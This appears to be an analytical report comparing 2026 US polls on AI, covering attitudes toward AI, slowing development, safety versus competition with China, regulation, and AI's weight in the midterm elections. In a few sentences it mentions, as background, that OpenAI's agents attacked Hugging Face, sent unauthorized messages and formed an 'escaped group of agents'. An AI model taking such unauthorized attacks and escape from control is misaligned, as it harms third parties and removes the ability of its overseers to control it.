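The margin of error for that change is about 5 points, so the 3-point fall could easily be chance. The fall is also the same size as the September rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Anyone who takes that rise as proof that Americans were turning against AI would also have to take Annenberg's figures as proof that they had been warming to it a few months earlier.

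Reuters and Ipsos also repeated a question about building new data centers in the US. In May, 41% of respondents were opposed, and in June, according to Ipsos (2026), 45% were. That increase equals the 4.0-point margin of error for the change, so it is at the edge of what chance could produce. Over the same month, the share who had heard nothing about the debates over data centers fell from 29% to 24%, but the share who saw AI's effect on society as negative went from 35% to 34%. Opposition to data centers can evidently grow without people's views of AI becoming more negative.

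| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading | Change | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44%, 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | +11 | Very probably |
| AP-NORC: more to hurt society | 44%, 2025 | 52%, July–August 2026 | +8 | Probably |
| Annenberg: negative impact on the US over a decade | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 | −3 | Not established |
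| Reuters/Ipsos: oppose new data centers | 41%, May 2026 | 45%, June 2026 | +4 | Borderline |
| Reuters/Ipsos: negative effect on society today | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | +3 | Not established |

Together, these surveys make it likely that Americans viewed AI more negatively in 2026 than in 2025. They also suggest that much of the change came early. Quinnipiac had recorded its 11-point rise by March, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the resignation from Anthropic. From March to July, neither Annenberg nor Ipsos found any worsening in views of AI's impact.

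### Why older polls cannot extend the series

Seven readings over six months are a short record. Earlier Reuters/Ipsos polls about AI asked different questions, so adding them to the series can make opinion appear to change when it did not.

On jobs, for example, 71% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025 were concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently", according to a Reuters report in the newspaper BusinessWorld. In June 2026, 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, a worry more common among Democrats (61%) than Republicans (47%), The Star reported. The 18-point difference doesn't show that concern fell, because the earlier question was about the whole country and the later one was about the respondent's own household. A retired couple could worry about job losses across the country without having any reason to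 worry about their own household.

Reuters reported that in the oldest of these polls, from May 2023, more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about AI's negative effects and 61% believed it could threaten civilization. Neither figure is comparable with the 39% of September 2026, because someone can fear what AI might do one day and still describe its effect now as mixed. Comparing them would cause the opposite problem by making opinion appear to have improved enormously.

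Using the same pollster does not solve the problem. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported in October on a poll by ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos. A majority calling AI bad for society would be at least 11 points above September's 39%. The Reuters/Ipsos series never moved by more than 3 points from one month to the next, so a difference in the questions is a more plausible explanation than a sudden drop in opinion of AI. When a poll offers a middle answer, as Ipsos did for Reuters, people with mixed views can choose it, but without one many of them have to choose a side.

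The same caution applies to polls from the same week. The Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September covered almost the same dates as Ipsos' interviews, but it surveyed adult citizens, with registered voters as a subgroup, while Ipsos surveyed all adults. YouGov's figures can help show when opinion changed only if they are compared with its earlier results for the same question. A gap between YouGov and Ipsos could come from differences in the wording, the panel or the group surveyed, even if nobody had changed their mind.

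### Whether the summer's events caused the change

Even a rise too large to be explained by chance would not show what caused it. The simplest evidence of a cause would be a poll just before an event and another just after it, with little other news in between. The monthly series comes close to this once, for OpenAI's announcement on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Ipsos interviewed people from 18 to 22 June and again from 24 to 26 July. According to Ipsos, the negative share was 34% and the "very negative" share was 19% both times.

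News of the attack therefore had no large immediate effect on answers to this question. Sampling error could still hide an effect of up to about 4 points, and the news may have taken longer to change opinion. OpenAI did not describe the agents' unauthorized messages until August, and METR's figure of about 700 attacking agents came out on 26 August, after Ipsos had finished that month's interviews.

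The September rise is harder to trace to a cause because several events occurred between the two polls. OpenAI published its findings, a researcher left Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and the heads of four AI companies endorsed a slower pace. Polls before and after each event would have helped to separate their effects. Ipsos conducted a poll for Reuters from 11 to 14 September, between the resignation and the poll that Lange reported, but its published description mentions no AI question.

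Growing pessimism about the country could have pushed the negative share up a little even without any news about AI, because the question on AI follows a long run of political ones. The share who thought the country was on the wrong track rose from 63% in March to 69% in August, and Trump's approval fell from 36% in March to 32% in September.

If the companies' calls for a slowdown had caused the rise, the negative share should have risen mainly among people who had followed the calls. Lange reported that 69% had followed them, but did not give the answers of followers and non-followers separately.

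That breakdown would probably be inconclusive, though. If followers alone had produced a 3-point rise, their negative share would have had to rise by 3/0.69 = 4.3 points. With about 880 followers and 400 others in the sample, the margin of error for a difference between the two groups is 6 points, so sampling error could easily hide a 4.3-point effect.

A bigger gap would be easier to detect but hard to interpret, because people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to follow news about its dangers. Ipsos could get around this by asking the question again of panel members who had answered it in August. If those who had followed the news had moved further towards "negative" than the rest, the news would be a much more likely cause. Ipsos could also show a summary of the events to a randomly chosen half of a new sample, but this would establish only that the news could change people's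 answers, not that it had done so in September.

Ipsos' own analysts emphasize causes older than any of these events. In *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), Clifford Young and Bernard Mendez attribute Americans' negative views to fears for jobs and for humanity, and to a widespread belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". Their explanation is consistent with the poll series, in which opinion was already clearly negative in March. But they do not test it against alternatives, and slow-moving causes like these better explain why opinion was negative than why negative views rose within a single month.

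The question about AI's effect may also be a poor measure of how the summer's news influenced opinion, because it is about society "today" and the warnings were about the future. Worry that AI companies had not gone far enough is a more natural response to an escaped group of agents or a researcher's resignation. But without an earlier reading of that worry, we can't tell whether it rose steeply over the summer to reach 73% or was just as high in the spring.

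## Comparing the answers with other polls

Four other organizations polled Americans nationally about AI within about three weeks of the Reuters/Ipsos interviews. CBS News published its results on 18 September 2026, CNN on 24 September, Quinnipiac University on 30 September and the AP-NORC Center on 8 October. None of them published results from the same questions that produced the 73% and 55% figures, so their polls can't confirm either figure exactly, but they can show whether Americans are just as wary of AI when another pollster recruits them differently and words the questions differently.

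AP-NORC used AmeriSpeak, NORC's probability-based panel, and interviewed people online and by phone (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Quinnipiac's poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). Quinnipiac's release counts answers that people "volunteer", which suggests that live interviewers asked the questions. The research company SSRS conducted CNN's poll of 1,206 adults (Song, *Are You Worried Too?*, 2026). CBS probably used YouGov's online opt-in panel, since it worked with YouGov on a similar survey in May (CBS News/YouGov, 2026).

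| Poll | Dates, 2026 | Base and method | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Interviews 17–20 September | 1,277 adults; online, very probably a probability-based panel | Whether slowing down AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | US adults; probably YouGov's online panel | Whether to slow or stop AI development | Most want to slow it but not stop it |
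| CNN/SSRS | Published 24 September | 1,206 adults; SSRS | Feelings about AI's rapid growth | 75% more fear and concern, 25% more hope and excitement |
| Quinnipiac | Interviews 24–27 September | 1,202 adults; probably live interviewers | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% little or none, 24% some or a lot |
| Quinnipiac | Same | Same | What US AI companies should do about the pace of development (four options) | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
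| Quinnipiac | Same | Same | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac | Same | Same | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned, 25% not |
| AP-NORC | Interviews 24–28 September | 2,140 adults; probability-based panel, online and phone | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

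Respondents in all five polls had heard much the same news. The last interviews ended on 28 September, the day before President Trump announced a voluntary safety agreement with AI companies, so the agreement could not have reassured any of them.

Sampling error alone could explain small differences between the polls. Quinnipiac's published margin implies a design effect of about 1.5. Combined with the larger design effect used earlier for Reuters/Ipsos, this gives a margin of error of between 4 and 5 points for the difference between the two polls. The 1-point gap between Reuters/Ipsos's 73% and Quinnipiac's 74% is within that margin, and a 4-point gap would be too.

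Some coverage misstated CNN's result, as happened with Reuters'. International Business Times' *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026) reported that 90% were more fearful than excited about AI's rapid development, and Song's opening paragraph makes a similar claim. The correct figure is 75%, according to News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM's *Three In Four Americans Concerned About AI Growth* (2026) and The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026). The higher number apparently came from a different question, in which 88% were fearful about AI surpassing human intelligence. Comparing the 90% figure with Reuters' results would show a much larger gap than the correct figure does.

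### Trust in AI companies and their leaders

The September result closest to Reuters' 73% on AI companies came from the Quinnipiac University Poll, where 74% had little or no trust in those companies' leaders. In that poll, 45% answered "none at all" and only 3% "a lot".

However, Quinnipiac asked about AI executives, while Reuters and Ipsos asked about safety precautions. A respondent might distrust the executives because of their wealth or politics without having any view on their safety work. Together, the results suggest widespread dissatisfaction with the companies, but the Quinnipiac poll didn't independently measure the worry that Reuters reported.

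Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports an older poll with a more direct question about safety. It covered 2,257 likely voters, interviewed online in November 2025. Of these, 70% distrusted the technology companies developing AI to "adequately prioritize safety" and 12% trusted them. Demand Progress is a progressive advocacy group that favors regulating technology companies, but its figure for distrust is slightly lower than Quinnipiac's. The poll predates the attack on Hugging Face by eight months, so doubt about the companies' commitment to safety was already widespread before that incident.

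The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) of March used a third version of the question and found that 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. That question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank or an employer, so the result is weaker evidence of what people think about the firms that build the models.

Many people probably judge AI leaders as a type, without knowing much about them individually. In January poll results from the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, 44% had no opinion of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while 30% viewed him unfavorably and 26% favorably. Only 18% had no opinion of Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta. Altman was in the news much more by September, but some of Quinnipiac's respondents may still have been thinking of technology executives they knew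 better.

People who distrust the companies may still want them to take responsibility for safety. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a Fox News poll in May, 54% of registered voters thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, compared with 51% for the federal government. Some of those voters may have meant that the companies should be responsible for making AI safe, not that they should write their own rules.

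### Why the answers on pace differ

AP-NORC asked whether AI is developing too fast, while Ipsos asked whether slowing it down would be a good or bad thing. Someone who finds the pace alarming but expects a slowdown to help only China would answer "too fast" to AP-NORC and "a bad thing" to Ipsos. Someone equally alarmed who doubts that anyone can slow AI down might have no answer for Ipsos. It is therefore unsurprising that more people said AI is developing too fast (64%) than favored a slowdown (55%).

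The 64% is close to what other pollsters have found. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a figure of 63% from a February survey. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, about 60% of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly.

Comparing AP-NORC with Pew also shows how people with no firm view may answer. In Pew's poll, 16% chose "not sure", 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone chose one of them. If opinion was stable between February and September, most people who would have said "not sure" chose "about right" or "too slow" in AP-NORC's poll. The lack of a "not sure" answer therefore probably did not inflate the 64%.

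The 55% who told Ipsos that a slowdown would be good are harder to reconcile with the 77% who told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down or stop. The 22-point gap is far too large to be chance, but 32% of Ipsos' respondents gave no view. If about two-thirds of them had picked "slow down" or "stop" from a list like Quinnipiac's, the results would match. That is a smaller share than the 81% who said a slowdown would be good among those who did give Ipsos a view, so the polls could differ this much even if opinion were the same.

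Quinnipiac's wording may also have raised support for slowing or stopping. The pollster asked what companies should do and gave a reason for stopping, which was to evaluate whether powerful systems were safe. Listing a complete stop as an option can also make slowing down look like the moderate choice. Going by Lange's account, Ipsos asked only whether a slowdown would be good or bad.

CBS News' finding that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it fits Quinnipiac's result, in which "slow down" beat "stop" by 17 points. But a headline that Americans don't want to stop AI describes only the majority. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% preferred to stop, more than twice the share who told Ipsos that a slowdown would be bad. The stop they chose was temporary, until the systems' safety could be evaluated.

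Support for stopping depends heavily on whether people can choose something milder. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a third supported both. Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose one answer, and most of those who wanted a change chose to slow down. The two surveys were about a year apart, but the difference in format is enough to explain much of the gap between 30% and nearly two-thirds.

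Some questions that mention pace don't measure whether people object to it. In March, 51% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people who welcomed the speed could have given that answer too.

CNN's 75% comes from a question that made people pick the stronger of two feelings about AI's rapid growth. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (July 2026) let them agree with both. It found that 61% were anxious about the rise of AI and 48% were excited about its possibilities for their lives, so at least 9% were both. In CNN's poll, only 25% chose hope and excitement. That is a fair measure of which feeling was stronger, but it doesn't show the many people who feared AI more than they welcomed it and still saw something to welcome.

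### Safety against competition

Lange's second 73% is the share of respondents who chose safety over staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% chose staying ahead. A Fox News poll in December 2025 offered a similar choice but named a rival. In it, 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach to manage potential risks to the US, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of "countries like China" (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

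A Fox News poll in May 2026 asked people to choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation, without mentioning a rival country. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of likely voters from mid-September, simply asked whether they prioritized safety or innovation more.

| Poll | Base | Cautious answer | Other answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Safe and responsible development: 73% | Staying ahead of the rest of the world: 23% | 4% |
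| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks: 80% | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China: 20% | About 0% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public interest: 80% | Promoting innovation: 19% | 1% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Safety: 76% | Innovation: 12% | 11% |

Quinnipiac's September poll adds another result of the same kind, with 81% wanting safety to come before innovation.

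Naming China in a question can change answers, because it turns an abstract race into a contest with a country many Americans distrust, but there is no sign that it is enough to overturn the majority for caution. Support for caution was 80% in both Fox News polls, only one of which mentioned China in the question. Reuters reported a lower figure, 73%, for a question that named no country.

This doesn't prove that naming China has no effect, because the polls differed in other ways. "Rapid" development may sound reckless beside a "careful" approach, and that could have offset the wish to compete. Fox News surveyed registered voters, while Ipsos surveyed all adults. A proper test would randomly split one sample in half and ask both halves the same question, naming China in only one version.

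Innovation got only 12% in the mid-September poll partly because respondents could answer "not sure". Among those who chose one of the two priorities, safety led by 86% to 14%, compared with 76% to 24% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Innovation is also a weaker reason to accept a risk than national advantage. But 19% chose innovation in Fox News' May poll, so the wording of the cautious answer and the missing "not sure" option also matter.

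### A poll with no named sponsor

*Trump and AI* doesn't name the organization that paid for it, although polling associations expect pollsters to disclose this. Its short methods description closely resembles those in AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) and Demand Progress' topline. All four polls used online panels of likely voters and weighted their results by nearly the same characteristics. The AI Policy Institute's poll also had the same number of respondents as *Trump and AI*, 1,007.

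That resemblance is not enough to identify the sponsor. Three organizations published polls in the same format, so the resemblance more likely comes from a shared pollster or template than from a shared sponsor. All three want stronger rules for AI, so an advocacy group could plausibly have sponsored the fourth poll too, but attributing it to any of the three would be a guess.

The questions give some idea of the poll's purpose. Respondents first said whether they approved of Trump, then whether they approved of his handling of AI policy, and only then what their own priority was. Next they said which priority they thought Trump held, and 55% answered innovation. The last two answers set up a contrast between voters who put safety first and a president they see as putting innovation first. Someone with no political aim could also find that contrast interesting, but readers should know that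 the 76% came from a poll built around it.

An advocacy group that sponsors a poll can get a result that helps its cause without falsifying anything, because it chooses the policy that people judge and the alternatives they compare it with. In its June poll, for instance, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between pairs of policies, and more voters chose mandatory safety and security standards than the alternative in every pair that included them. The result is informative about those pairs, but the institute chose which alternatives to include.

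Sponsors can also claim more than their data show. In January the AI Policy Institute found that 55% of voters in states with competitive Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19% were more excited about its potential growth. The institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Mark Beall, a lobbyist at the AI Policy Network, as saying "that's why we need AI legislation now". Concern about risks is a reason to consider legislation, but it doesn't show that voters support any particular law.

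A sponsor can also leave unwelcome answers unpublished, and outsiders usually can't tell. The Tech Oversight Project did publish at least one answer favorable to AI, since its January topline includes the 60% who agreed that AI would enable scientific breakthroughs. News organizations also have an incentive to lead with the most striking number, as the headlines about the Reuters and CNN polls show.

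The 76% result on safety versus innovation falls between Reuters' 73% and Quinnipiac's 81%, so there is little sign that a sponsor distorted it. A writer who uses the figure should say that it comes from an online poll of likely voters with no named sponsor. Fox News and Quinnipiac asked similar questions and disclosed who they were, so there is little reason to rely on this poll instead.

### Benefits, use and competition with China

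Supporters of faster development can find evidence in the same polls. CBS News reported optimism about scientific advances from AI, though pessimism outweighed optimism overall. In the Annenberg survey from early 2026, 57% expected AI to have positive effects on medical research, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Medical research was the only area where the public was optimistic. Quinnipiac found in September that 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 53% expected the reverse.

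Confidence in AI can also be higher than trust in the people who run AI companies. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that 46% were confident in AI to act in the public interest. That is nearly twice the 24% who told Quinnipiac they had at least some trust in AI companies' leaders. A person might trust a chatbot they find useful but doubt the executives behind it.

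More Americans are also using AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that personal use, including occasional use, rose from 36% in April 2025 to 50% in November among people aged 60 and over, and from 50% to 66% among those aged 45 to 59. In Fox News' December poll, 48% of voters used AI at least monthly, up 6 points since June.

Rising use is good evidence that people find AI worthwhile, and it weakens any claim that the public rejects it. It is weaker evidence that people don't want AI companies to be cautious. Some people use AI because their employer expects it, and even willing users can want its makers to take more care, as drivers can want stricter safety standards for cars. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI. Fox News found that concern had grown along with use, with 63% of voters extremely or very worried in December, up 7 points from two years earlier.

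Competition with China matters to a large share of the public, but how large depends on how strongly people must feel about it to be counted. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), AP-NORC found that slightly fewer than half considered competing with China an extremely or very important goal for the government's approach to AI, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. The two polls' results on China are compatible if Quinnipiac's 69% includes people who answered "somewhat important", as its 91% in favor of establishing guardrails for AI does. Pew's figure for US leadership in AI was also much higher when it included "somewhat important" answers.

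In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of respondents put safety before innovation and 69% considered staying ahead of China important, so at least half held both views. Claims Journal wrote that it was unclear how these respondents ranked safety against competition with China. Reuters/Ipsos and Fox News asked other Americans to rank similar goals, and between three and four times as many chose caution as chose staying ahead.

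In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The share who said this of competing with China was around 30 points lower, even when respondents could rate every goal as important.

### Party and age

Reuters published no party breakdown, but other polls suggest where the parties would agree. *Trump and AI* found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety over innovation. Fox News found a similar gap in May, when 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put the public interest first.

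The partisan gap is wider on questions about the pace of AI development or the companies. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats but 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In Demand Progress' poll, 78% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans distrusted the companies to prioritize safety. This may be because Republicans who value safety in general are reluctant to criticize an industry whose growth Trump supports.

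The Republican majority on the pace of AI development is uncertain. If Republicans made up about a third of AP-NORC's sample, the margin of error for their 54% would be about 5 points, so the true share could be just under half. Bipartisan agreement is therefore well supported on putting safety first, but much less so on the speed of development.

Age patterns are even less consistent, and neither younger nor older people are more cautious in every poll. AP-NORC found more concern about the pace of development among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over. But in Fox News' poll on the pace of AI use, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to think it too fast. Results from Fox News' other polls also conflict. In December, young voters were keener than older ones on careful development, but in May, 88% of the older group put the public interest ahead of innovation,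 compared with only 66% of the younger group.

### What holds across methods and wordings

The preference for safety is the most consistent finding. Safety led by at least 50 points in every poll that set it against innovation or competition and published the percentages for both sides. Between them, those polls used an online panel very probably recruited at random, phone and text interviews with people drawn from voter lists, and online panels of likely voters. A flaw in one method could not explain so large a lead in all of them.

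Few people in any of the polls opposed moving more slowly on AI. 13% told Ipsos that a slowdown would be bad, and between 2% and 8% told AP-NORC, Pew and Fox News that AI was moving too slowly. The Quinnipiac and Demand Progress polls also found low trust in AI companies, despite their different samples and sponsors.

The size of the majority for a slowdown depends much more on the question. Reuters' 55% is the lowest of the September figures for a slowdown, largely because so many people gave no view. The other results make it less likely that chance or an unusual sample produced this slight majority. They don't show that a firm majority would accept a slowdown if told of a specific drawback, because none of the published results on pace comes from a question that included one.

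Polls that agree can also share the same errors. People who refuse every survey are missing from all of them, and the September polls all followed the same few weeks of alarming news. Later polls, taken in a quieter month and with questions that mention the drawbacks of delay, would be a stronger test than another September poll with a similar result.

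## What the poll says about federal regulation and what Washington did

Most respondents in September wanted federal officials to play "a major role in setting safety standards" for AI, reported Lange, who gave no percentage. Two weeks later, Reuters and Ipsos finished another poll with more detailed results on whether voters thought Washington was taking AI's risks seriously and whether they wanted stricter rules.

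### The October poll

Reuters published the results on 7 October. The poll lasted six days and ended on Monday 5 October, so interviewing probably began on 30 September, the day after President Trump announced a voluntary safety agreement with AI companies. International Business Times reported the main figures in English. Most other details come from *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Chinese-language article by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. A dash in the table marks a figure missing from the Taiwanese article.

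| Answer | Registered voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Trump administration does not take AI risks seriously enough, or at all | 57% | – | About a third |
| Congress does not take AI risks seriously enough, or at all | 54% | – | – |
| Want stricter government regulation of AI | – | 80% | 61% |
| Support limits on building data centers | 56% | 69% | 43% |
| See AI as a threat to American workers | 84% | – | – |
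| Worry that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% | – | – |
| Oppose the US government using AI to choose targets for military strikes | 57% | – | – |

More voters saw AI as a threat to workers than said the same of competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%).

A majority of respondents wanted stricter rules, according to Reuters' opening sentence, which appears in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). If independents fell between the two parties, as they did on data centers, the overall figure was between 61% and 80%. The majority among Republicans is probably real too, because with a margin of error like August's 5.6 points for Republicans, their true share would be at least 55%.

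Among Republicans, 61% wanted stricter rules, but only about a third thought the administration took the risks too lightly. At least 28% of Republicans therefore wanted stricter rules without making that criticism. They may trust Trump to introduce the rules, or they may not blame him for the lack of them.

### Why registered voters and all adults give different figures

September's percentages are for all adults and October's are for registered voters, so the two can't be compared directly. Trump's approval in August, 33% among all adults and 37% among registered voters, shows how much the base can matter. Of the adults Ipsos interviewed that month, 78% were registered to vote. If x is the approval rate among the other 22%, then

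0.78 × 37 + 0.22 × x = 33

and x is roughly 20%. A difference of only 4 points between the two published figures therefore came from a much larger difference between people who were registered and people who were not.

The same could be true of the October results. If 40% of unregistered adults thought the administration took AI risks too lightly, the figure for all adults would be 53% instead of 57%. If 70% did, it would be 60%. Unregistered adults probably also know less about politics. In August, 18% of all adults had not heard of the prominent Republican Marco Rubio, compared with 13% of registered voters. Many unregistered adults may have no view on how seriously Congress takes AI.

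According to 商傳媒, opposition to letting AI choose targets for military strikes rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in September 2026. But Ipsos described its August 2025 results as the views of Americans, not of registered voters. If the 49% covers all adults, part of the 8-point rise could come from comparing registered voters with all adults.

The September and October questions also differed. Someone could want federal officials to play a major role in setting standards but think the existing rules are strict enough, or want stricter rules but prefer that the states write them. Both polls support the broad conclusion that most Americans want more government involvement in AI safety, but neither can be used to fill in a percentage missing from the other.

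### From a majority to a mandate

Supporters of regulation can argue that such majorities give Congress a mandate to act. For that to be true, voters who want "stricter rules" must also accept the downsides, broadly agree on what the rules should be, and trust the government to write them. Politicians will feel bound by the mandate only if the issue affects how people vote.

Support for federal regulation is strong when the only downside is slower development. In a Gallup survey conducted before the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards under a similar condition.

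Support for regulation looks weaker when a poll question raises the risk of losing American leadership. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might allow countries like China to take the lead. Of these voters, 43% said limited regulation, 33% said strict regulation, and 23% were not sure. The 10-point lead has a margin of error of about 5 points, so more voters did see limited regulation as the bigger risk. But they were a plurality, well short of the 80% in Gallup's survey.

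The two questions are not directly comparable because Gallup asked what the government should do, while Napolitan asked which risk was greater. A voter who fears China more might still want safety rules that do little to slow American companies. Even so, Napolitan's result suggests that people who accept slower progress might not accept losing the lead to China. Trump's argument against a slowdown depends on the risk of losing that lead.

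A slightly larger share of Republicans (48%) than Democrats (42%) saw limited regulation as the bigger risk. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that fear of China makes Republicans oppose regulation.

People agree less when pollsters ask about something specific. In October, 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation of AI, but 43% supported limits on building data centers. Among Democrats, 80% and 69% did. Gallup did not ask which safety rules people wanted to keep, so the 80% in its poll could include people with very different laws in mind.

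People also disagree about which dangers are serious. The October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked about several possible consequences of AI's growth, and ABC News reported the shares who saw a high risk of each:

| Possible consequence | See a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
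| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Each of these risks would call for a different kind of law. Security standards for AI models could reduce hacking but would do little for someone who loses a job to AI. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk of hacking, so rules against it would probably be the easiest to agree on. Inequality divided the parties much more, with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans seeing a high risk. The 33% for extinction is large for such an extreme outcome, but it suggests that most people who want stricter rules have other harms in mind.

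Opinion was also divided on whether companies should keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on the rules. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55% wanted development to continue and 27% favored a pause, according to CNBC figures quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

Voters also showed little agreement on who should regulate AI, even though 8 in 10 wanted careful development (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). Lawmakers therefore have broad support for doing something about safety, but they cannot determine the details of a bill from the polls.

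**Trust in the government.** Many people who want the government to act doubt that it will act well. In a May survey of 2,064 adults, CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds thought US government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Most Democrats and independents held that view, while Republicans were divided.

That result has two possible meanings. Some respondents may doubt that any government could control such a fast-moving technology, which would be a reason to regulate less. Others may think the present government could control it but won't try, which would be a complaint about too little regulation. The Annenberg survey from early 2026 supports the second reading. Nearly two-thirds of its respondents, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

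Neither party has won much confidence on AI policy. WCBM's *Americans have little confidence in lawmakers managing AI policy* describes an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 33% had little confidence in either party's ability to manage AI policy and 24% saw no difference between the parties. If both figures come from the same question, 57% preferred neither party on AI.

Distrust of Washington is a stronger argument against giving politicians wide discretion than against regulation itself. People can think poorly of Congress and still want food inspected. Someone who distrusts both the companies and Washington has good reason to prefer rules that let outsiders check compliance, for example through independent audits with published results.

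### How much AI matters to voters

The last part of the mandate argument has the weakest support. In August, Ipsos asked what the country's most important problem was. The economy, unemployment and jobs came first with 22%, followed by threats to democratic values with 13% and corruption with 11%. AI was not among the published categories. Even if all of the 7% who answered "Other" meant AI, AI would have tied with immigration and political violence for fourth place.

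That 7% is an upper limit only on the share of people who named AI as a problem in its own right. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI could have chosen the economy, and someone worried about AI-made propaganda could have chosen threats to democracy. The question also came before the resignation from Anthropic and the companies' calls for a slowdown.

Polls closer to the 3 November midterm elections had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 84% of registered voters in October called the economy very important to their vote. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) ranked the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as the top issues. The day before the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that an AP-NORC survey placed the economy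 and living costs well ahead of AI.

Voters' answers on election day also left little room for AI as the top issue. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about 4 in 10 called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about 3 in 10 for all other issues.

AI looks much more important when a pollster asks about it alone. In May, 40% of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters in another survey considered it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection.

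These results are consistent with the rankings, because a voter can call ten issues urgent but name only one as the most important. Ratings measure whether people would welcome action, while rankings are better evidence of what a politician might lose by doing nothing.

Judging by two surveys, many people who voted in November took data centers into account without making AI their main reason for choosing a candidate. Data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote".

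Party loyalty could also outweigh opposition to data centers. CBS News found that most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Individual races don't show a clear effect either. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers before the election, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

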